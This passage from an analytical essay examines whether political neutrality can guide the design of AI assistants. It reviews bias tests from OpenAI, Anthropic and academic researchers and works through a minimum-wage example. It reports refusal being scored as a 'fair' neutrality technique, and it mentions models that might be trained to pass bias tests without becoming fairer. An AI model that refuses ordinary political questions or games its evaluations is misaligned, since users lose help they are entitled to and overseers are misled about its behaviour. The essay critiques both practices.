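| C | 0.60 | 0.60 |

We first reject any answer that we could replace with one that is better for one side and no worse for the other. This rules out C, because both sides prefer B. We then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides, which is B. Without the first step, we could end up choosing a refusal that gets equal scores because it annoys both sides.

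Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 issues, including abortion and immigration. On every issue, at least one answer got high approval from both sides. The most successful kind gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 per cent, and was less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of answers that took their own side.

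This is good evidence that opponents can often agree on what a fair answer looks like. The definition also makes neutrality attainable, since some available answer will always do best by it. But Stray and colleagues make neutrality attainable partly by changing the ideal. Both sides might approve of an answer that ignores a third group or gradually moves its readers towards one side, so an answer can meet their standard without being neutral in effect.

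### Should an assistant be neutral at all?

Fisher and colleagues also give reasons why neutrality may be undesirable even if it is possible, including that people prefer models that agree with them and that private companies have a right to free speech. Neither is a strong objection. Many people would prefer a doctor who told them they were healthy whether or not it was true, and a newspaper's right to print a partisan article is not a reason to print it.

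The concern about evidence is more serious. If one viewpoint has weaker evidence, treating both viewpoints equally may require an assistant to repeat falsehoods. Suppose a government says unemployment fell last year, the opposition says it rose, and reliable figures show a fall from 6 to 5 per cent. An assistant that presented both claims as equally credible would mislead its users.

The best reply is to narrow the ideal so that it requires an assistant to be neutral between values but not between true and false claims. Stray and colleagues restrict their definition to questions such as whether people favour carbon taxes, and exclude questions such as whether the climate is changing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares the two online encyclopedias, adapts Wikipedia's neutrality rule. Under its definition, a neutral article presents all significant views fairly and in proportion,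 separates facts from opinions, and doesn't exaggerate fringe views.

A narrower ideal also avoids the contradiction of being neutral about everything, because it openly takes sides on tolerance and evidence. But someone has to decide which views are significant and which questions the evidence has settled. For example, whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would disappear and partly on how to weigh those jobs against higher pay for everyone else. An assistant can report the best estimates of the job losses and leave the weighing to the user. If economists disagree about the estimates, it should report that too. A developer who presents only one side's figures as settled favours that side while appearing to stick to the facts.

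## Can neutrality still guide the design of an AI assistant?

A company that wants its assistant to be neutral between values, but not between true and false claims, has to turn that goal into specific tasks for its engineers. They write down how the assistant should answer, choose proxies for neutrality and score a model on them. Then they change the model's training or instructions and score it again.

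Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes most of these steps. The company's written aims include using neutral terms instead of loaded ones where possible, and describing each side's views in a way that side would accept. In training, Anthropic rewards the model for answers that fit certain written traits. One trait is that nobody should be able to tell from its answers whether it is conservative or liberal. The company also puts its aims into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation in the Claude app.

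### Eight techniques

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality and mark each one on fairness, among other things.

| Technique | What happens | Passes on fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Yes |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering | Yes |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable views | Yes |
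| Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels it as biased | No |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers in the same way whoever asks and whichever side the question concerns | Yes |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own views | No |
| System transparency | The company publishes the assistant's known biases | No |
| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among assistants with different biases | Yes |

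Fisher and colleagues define fairness almost exactly as they define neutrality, so by their own assessment, three of the eight techniques sacrifice the neutrality they are supposed to approximate. These three may still be worth using because they give users more control, but that benefit is separate from neutrality.

The researchers also tested the techniques for single answers on a set of American questions. They decided in advance that questions about how to vote and about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should get direct answers, that very harmful requests should be refused, and that contested political questions should get several views. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 88.6 per cent of the voting questions directly and gave several views on 99.3 per cent of the political ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8 per cent of the questions about rights. R1, from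 the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so on about 21 per cent of the political questions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so on about 8 per cent.

These figures measure agreement with the researchers' choices. Someone who thinks the right to own property is politically contested would prefer Claude's answers to the direct ones. GPT-4o marked the answers, including its own, and two people who checked 15 answers from each set found only 75 per cent agreement. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the test is now more useful as an example of a method than as a ranking.

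### What the developers measured

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company's researchers wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. One immigration question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and another includes the complaint that the country "is being invaded".

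A version of GPT-5 then marked each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The bias scale ran from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

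The researchers had also written reference answers to illustrate what they wanted, and even these did not score zero. We would expect this if the ideal is unattainable, but it makes low scores hard to interpret, because part of a score of 0.05 may come from strict marking.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. The figure may be this low partly because people mostly ask ChatGPT about other things. If 1 answer in 1,000 concerned politics, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that the study doesn't match the company's talk of objectivity. Two of the five faults do concern how the assistant treats the person asking, and only indirectly whether it is fair to both sides.

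Anthropic published its own test a month later. Its researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. A pair of answers counts as even-handed if both are helpful and they are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

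Anthropic separately counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Llama 4 came last for even-handedness but fourth on this count, ahead of Gemini, which had come first for even-handedness. The comparison also favoured Claude in one respect, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that tells them to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

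When GPT-5 marked a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. In a similar exercise, human markers agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time. But agreement doesn't show that markers are right, since they may share a bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. Comparing two essays is a different task, but the finding gives developers a reason to check a model's marks against the opinions of people from both sides.

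According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two markers' results for even-handedness differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the markers, sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Anthropic says it chose its criteria as a "happy medium between comprehensiveness and achievability". Hardly any pair of answers would have passed if both had to use a word like "although" within the first ten words, but if only their length were compared, a model could have passed while arguing much more persuasively for one side. A score of 95 per cent is therefore measured against a standard that Anthropic chose partly because it was achievable, and nobody can calculate from it how far a model is from complete neutrality.

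Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the same as the 2025 models. Scores this high leave little room to show improvement, so the details become more informative. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that Opus 5 treated the two sides of each pair more alike than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was more likely to write a fuller essay for one side or attach disclaimers to only one. Opus 5 also refused less often.

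In the Claude app, Opus 5 also acknowledged opposing views in 75.8 per cent of its answers, compared with 59.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. It isn't clear that this brings Opus 5 closer to neutrality. A student who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a paragraph for the other side, and a pair of essays arguing opposite sides can be just as even-handed without one.

### What everyone else measured

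The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked 10,007 Americans to judge pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, collecting 180,126 judgements. Their summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), reports that people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and that many Democrats agreed. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models this way on 18 of the 30 questions.

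The researchers also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made the models' answers more ambivalent, and that users, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in them. So at least part of the perceived slant is easy to reduce.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that users judged Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Gemini also came first in Anthropic's test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came fifth of six. The two studies used different versions of the models, so they agree only loosely, but this suggests that the tests measure something in common. Public perception is not a final authority either, since supporters of one party may see a slant in an accurate answer.

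*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to answer 46 policy questions as if they were voters, and placed the models and real voters on one scale. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model fell on the Democratic side, though xAI's Grok models were on average the most conservative. The scale captures only 32 per cent of the variation in the answers. An assistant that picks the Democratic answer in a survey may still treat both sides fairly when a user asks it to explain a dispute.

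A left-right scale can also miss other kinds of favouritism. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left, the far right and the greens. A test that compared only the two largest parties would have found little favouritism.

None of these tests measures how an assistant changes its users' opinions. The same paper describes an experiment in which Trump supporters moved towards Joe Biden after debating with a model. A model could conceivably do well on all the tests above and still shift users' opinions in this way.

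### An aim or a condition of sale?

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it said that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among that version's user-level rules, which are defaults that users can override. Objectivity is therefore the assistant's default aim, but a user can still ask for a partisan speech.

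Anthropic's constitution, whose current version dates from January 2026, describes the values the company wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic, it includes the principle that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. This is also an aim, and Anthropic admits that its instructions are not foolproof and that Claude may not follow them.

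The companies come closest to claiming they have achieved neutrality when they report their scores. OpenAI, for example, calls its models "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted questions. The companies' language can also become more cautious. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that OpenAI dropped a reference to political neutrality from a draft policy document. A spokesperson said this was to streamline the draft and that the company's other documents still stressed objectivity.

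In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the federal government. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that AI systems the government buys must demonstrate "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". The order tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In Rawls's terms, this is mostly a demand for neutrality of aim. The order also lets developers meet part of the requirement by disclosing such judgements, for example in a published system prompt. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

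A contract condition needs a pass mark, and complete neutrality can't be that mark if no system can achieve it. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers who studied perceived slant, objects that the administration's demand gives no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Sellers will have a reason to pass whatever test officials choose as a proxy, whether or not their assistants treat people more fairly. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the administration was intensifying its campaign. The timing gives outsiders a reason to check that work, though it doesn't make the work any worse.

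### Should the minimum wage rise?

Suppose an American user asks two assistants whether the minimum wage should rise. One refuses to discuss it. The other writes an essay in favour of a rise, although the user didn't ask for only one side.

A third assistant gives the case for each side, with the evidence. It might report that in 2021 the Congressional Budget Office, which produces forecasts for Congress, estimated that raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by 2025 would eliminate about 1.4 million jobs and lift about 900,000 people out of poverty. It would add that some economists expect much smaller job losses, and leave the user to weigh the losses against the gains.

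This is how four of the proxies would probably apply to these replies:

| Proxy | Refusal | One-sided essay | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues' fairness | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| OpenAI's five faults | Fault: refusing without a good reason | Fault: covering one side more fully | No fault |
| Anthropic's even-handedness | Low, since nobody gets help | Depends on the answer to the opposite request | High, if the opposite request gets similar help |
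| Balanced approval | Equal but low | High on one side only | High on both sides |

The third reply is closer to the ideal of neutrality than the second, because the second is an essay that favours one answer to a question about values and the third doesn't favour any. All four proxies are consistent with this ranking. The third reply also does better than the refusal on three of the proxies, and equally well on Fisher and colleagues' measure of fairness. Most people would prefer the third reply anyway because it is more useful.

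Whether the refusal is more neutral than the essay depends on the proxy. By Fisher and colleagues' measure, it is. By Anthropic's measure, the second assistant could be more even-handed than one that refuses everybody, provided it writes an equally good essay against a rise whenever the user seems to be a conservative. The second assistant would then be practising reflective neutrality, which Fisher and colleagues mark as unfair. If the user had asked for an essay in favour of a rise, there would be no reason for OpenAI's marker to penalise the assistant for writing one.

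The proxies can also rank two replies differently when both replies present both sides. Suppose reply A spends 150 words on each side but cites two studies for a rise and none against it. Reply B spends 200 words on one side and 100 on the other, but cites one good study for each. A is closer to neutral by word count, but not by evidence. Anthropic's criteria include both depth and strength of evidence, so markers have to decide how much each matters, and they may decide differently.

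Even a true statement can seem to favor one side. An assistant could avoid the question of whether to raise the federal minimum wage by saying that it was $7.25 in both 2009 and 2025, but this may sound like a hint that a rise is overdue. Because of inflation, a worker in 2025 needed almost $11 to buy what $7.25 bought in 2009. The assistant could therefore describe the wage as unchanged in dollars or as cut by about a third in what it can buy. It can give both descriptions, but it still has to choose which to put first.

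### Does neutrality pass the tests?

The first test for a guiding ideal is whether it ranks the options people actually have, and neutrality does reasonably well on it. Developers can use neutrality to reject unrequested partisan essays and disclaimers that appear on only one side, but they have to decide what to measure before they can use it to choose between replies A and B.

Aiming at neutrality also helps developers find some of their own faults. OpenAI's researchers found that charged liberal questions pulled their models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones, and Anthropic's published results in which Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than Claude. Neither admission did much harm to the company that made it. Outsiders made the more embarrassing finding that users saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

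Outsiders can check some of these companies' claims of progress but not others. Anthropic published its questions and marking instructions, so anyone can repeat its test. It has also asked three outside organisations to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and groups from across the political spectrum, and it published sample questions and simplified marking instructions with its study. But outsiders can't check its estimate for ordinary use, because that estimate is based on private conversations.

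The fourth test is whether people change what they do when they fall short. They seem to, since OpenAI's newer models scored lower for bias and Claude's disclaimers became more balanced. But new models differ from old ones in many ways, and neither company traces its improvement to a particular change in training, so we can't tell how much the pursuit of neutrality contributed. Developers might also train a model to do well on the test without making it fairer elsewhere. Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several conflicting measures partly because a model that has to do well on all of them is less likely to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one. They also want developers to state how much inconsistency between the measures they will accept.

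Neutrality does worst on the last test. Neither company explains in its report on its bias test what would lead it to give up the aim. One possible reason would be a study showing that people who read balanced answers about the minimum wage end up knowing less about it than people who read two openly partisan essays. A developer who would keep the same policy whatever such a study found would be treating neutrality as beyond question.

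By these tests, neutrality guides developers when they turn it into specific comparisons, such as whether a Democrat and a Republican get equally good help with the same task. The general demand for no bias in any direction guides them much less. A company that cited a score of 95 per cent as proof that its assistant was neutral would be using the ideal as a comforting fiction, even if the score was accurate.

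### Would an attainable aim be better?

If the particular comparisons provide most of the guidance, developers could adopt them as their aim and stop talking about neutrality. They could also disclose an assistant's leanings instead of trying to hide them.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a form of disclosure that they call a Political Nutrition Label. It would include the assistant's leanings on economic and social questions, the sources of its training text, and the make-up of the teams that developed and rated it. A company can publish an accurate label even though it can't make a completely neutral assistant.

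Some evidence suggests that disclosing bias would protect users. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers warned Republicans that models may lean left and Democrats that they may lean right. The warnings made the models less persuasive. But Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models still influenced the political decisions of people who knew about the bias, so disclosure may reduce the models' influence without removing it.

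Disclosure could also lead people to choose assistants that agree with them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. The study found that 88.8 per cent of liberals and three quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. A range of openly biased assistants may be balanced as a whole even though most people use only one.

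A more basic problem is that a label such as "leans left" requires someone to decide what an answer with no lean would look like, and the label was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. A company can avoid this problem by publishing its instructions and the assistant's answers without interpreting them, but few users would read them.

The better replacement is a promise to treat named viewpoints fairly. On the minimum wage, a company could name three positions: raise it to $15, raise it in line with inflation, or leave it alone. It could promise to help supporters of each equally well, and define "equally well" as scores within 3 percentage points of one another. Because the company could keep this promise completely, it couldn't excuse a failure by saying that no system is perfect. Laudan would not object to the goal, since the company could describe it, reach it and recognise when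 it had done so.

This is a strong case, and it seems right about setting targets. The best reply concerns people whose view isn't on the list. Some Americans want to abolish the minimum wage. An assistant could keep its promise to the other three groups perfectly while giving these people a caricature of their position. The company would have no reason to address their complaint if keeping the promise were its only aim. Such unequal treatment can happen, as it did in the translations of European Parliament speeches, which favoured the traditional parties on both sides over the smaller ones.

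If the company adds the fourth view, as a defender of the promise could propose, it needs a reason for doing so. The obvious reason is that the assistant treats some people's political views worse than others' without good cause. This reason relies on the ideal of neutrality, now as a standard for criticising the list rather than a target for the assistant to hit. The company can use both the promise and the ideal. Engineers can work to meet the promise this year, then use the ideal to decide what to look for when they revise it.

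But neutrality can't settle which views to leave off the list. Some people have held that employers should pay some workers less because of their race. A company that leaves this view off its list isn't being neutral towards the people who hold it. It can defend the omission only by saying the view is unjust.
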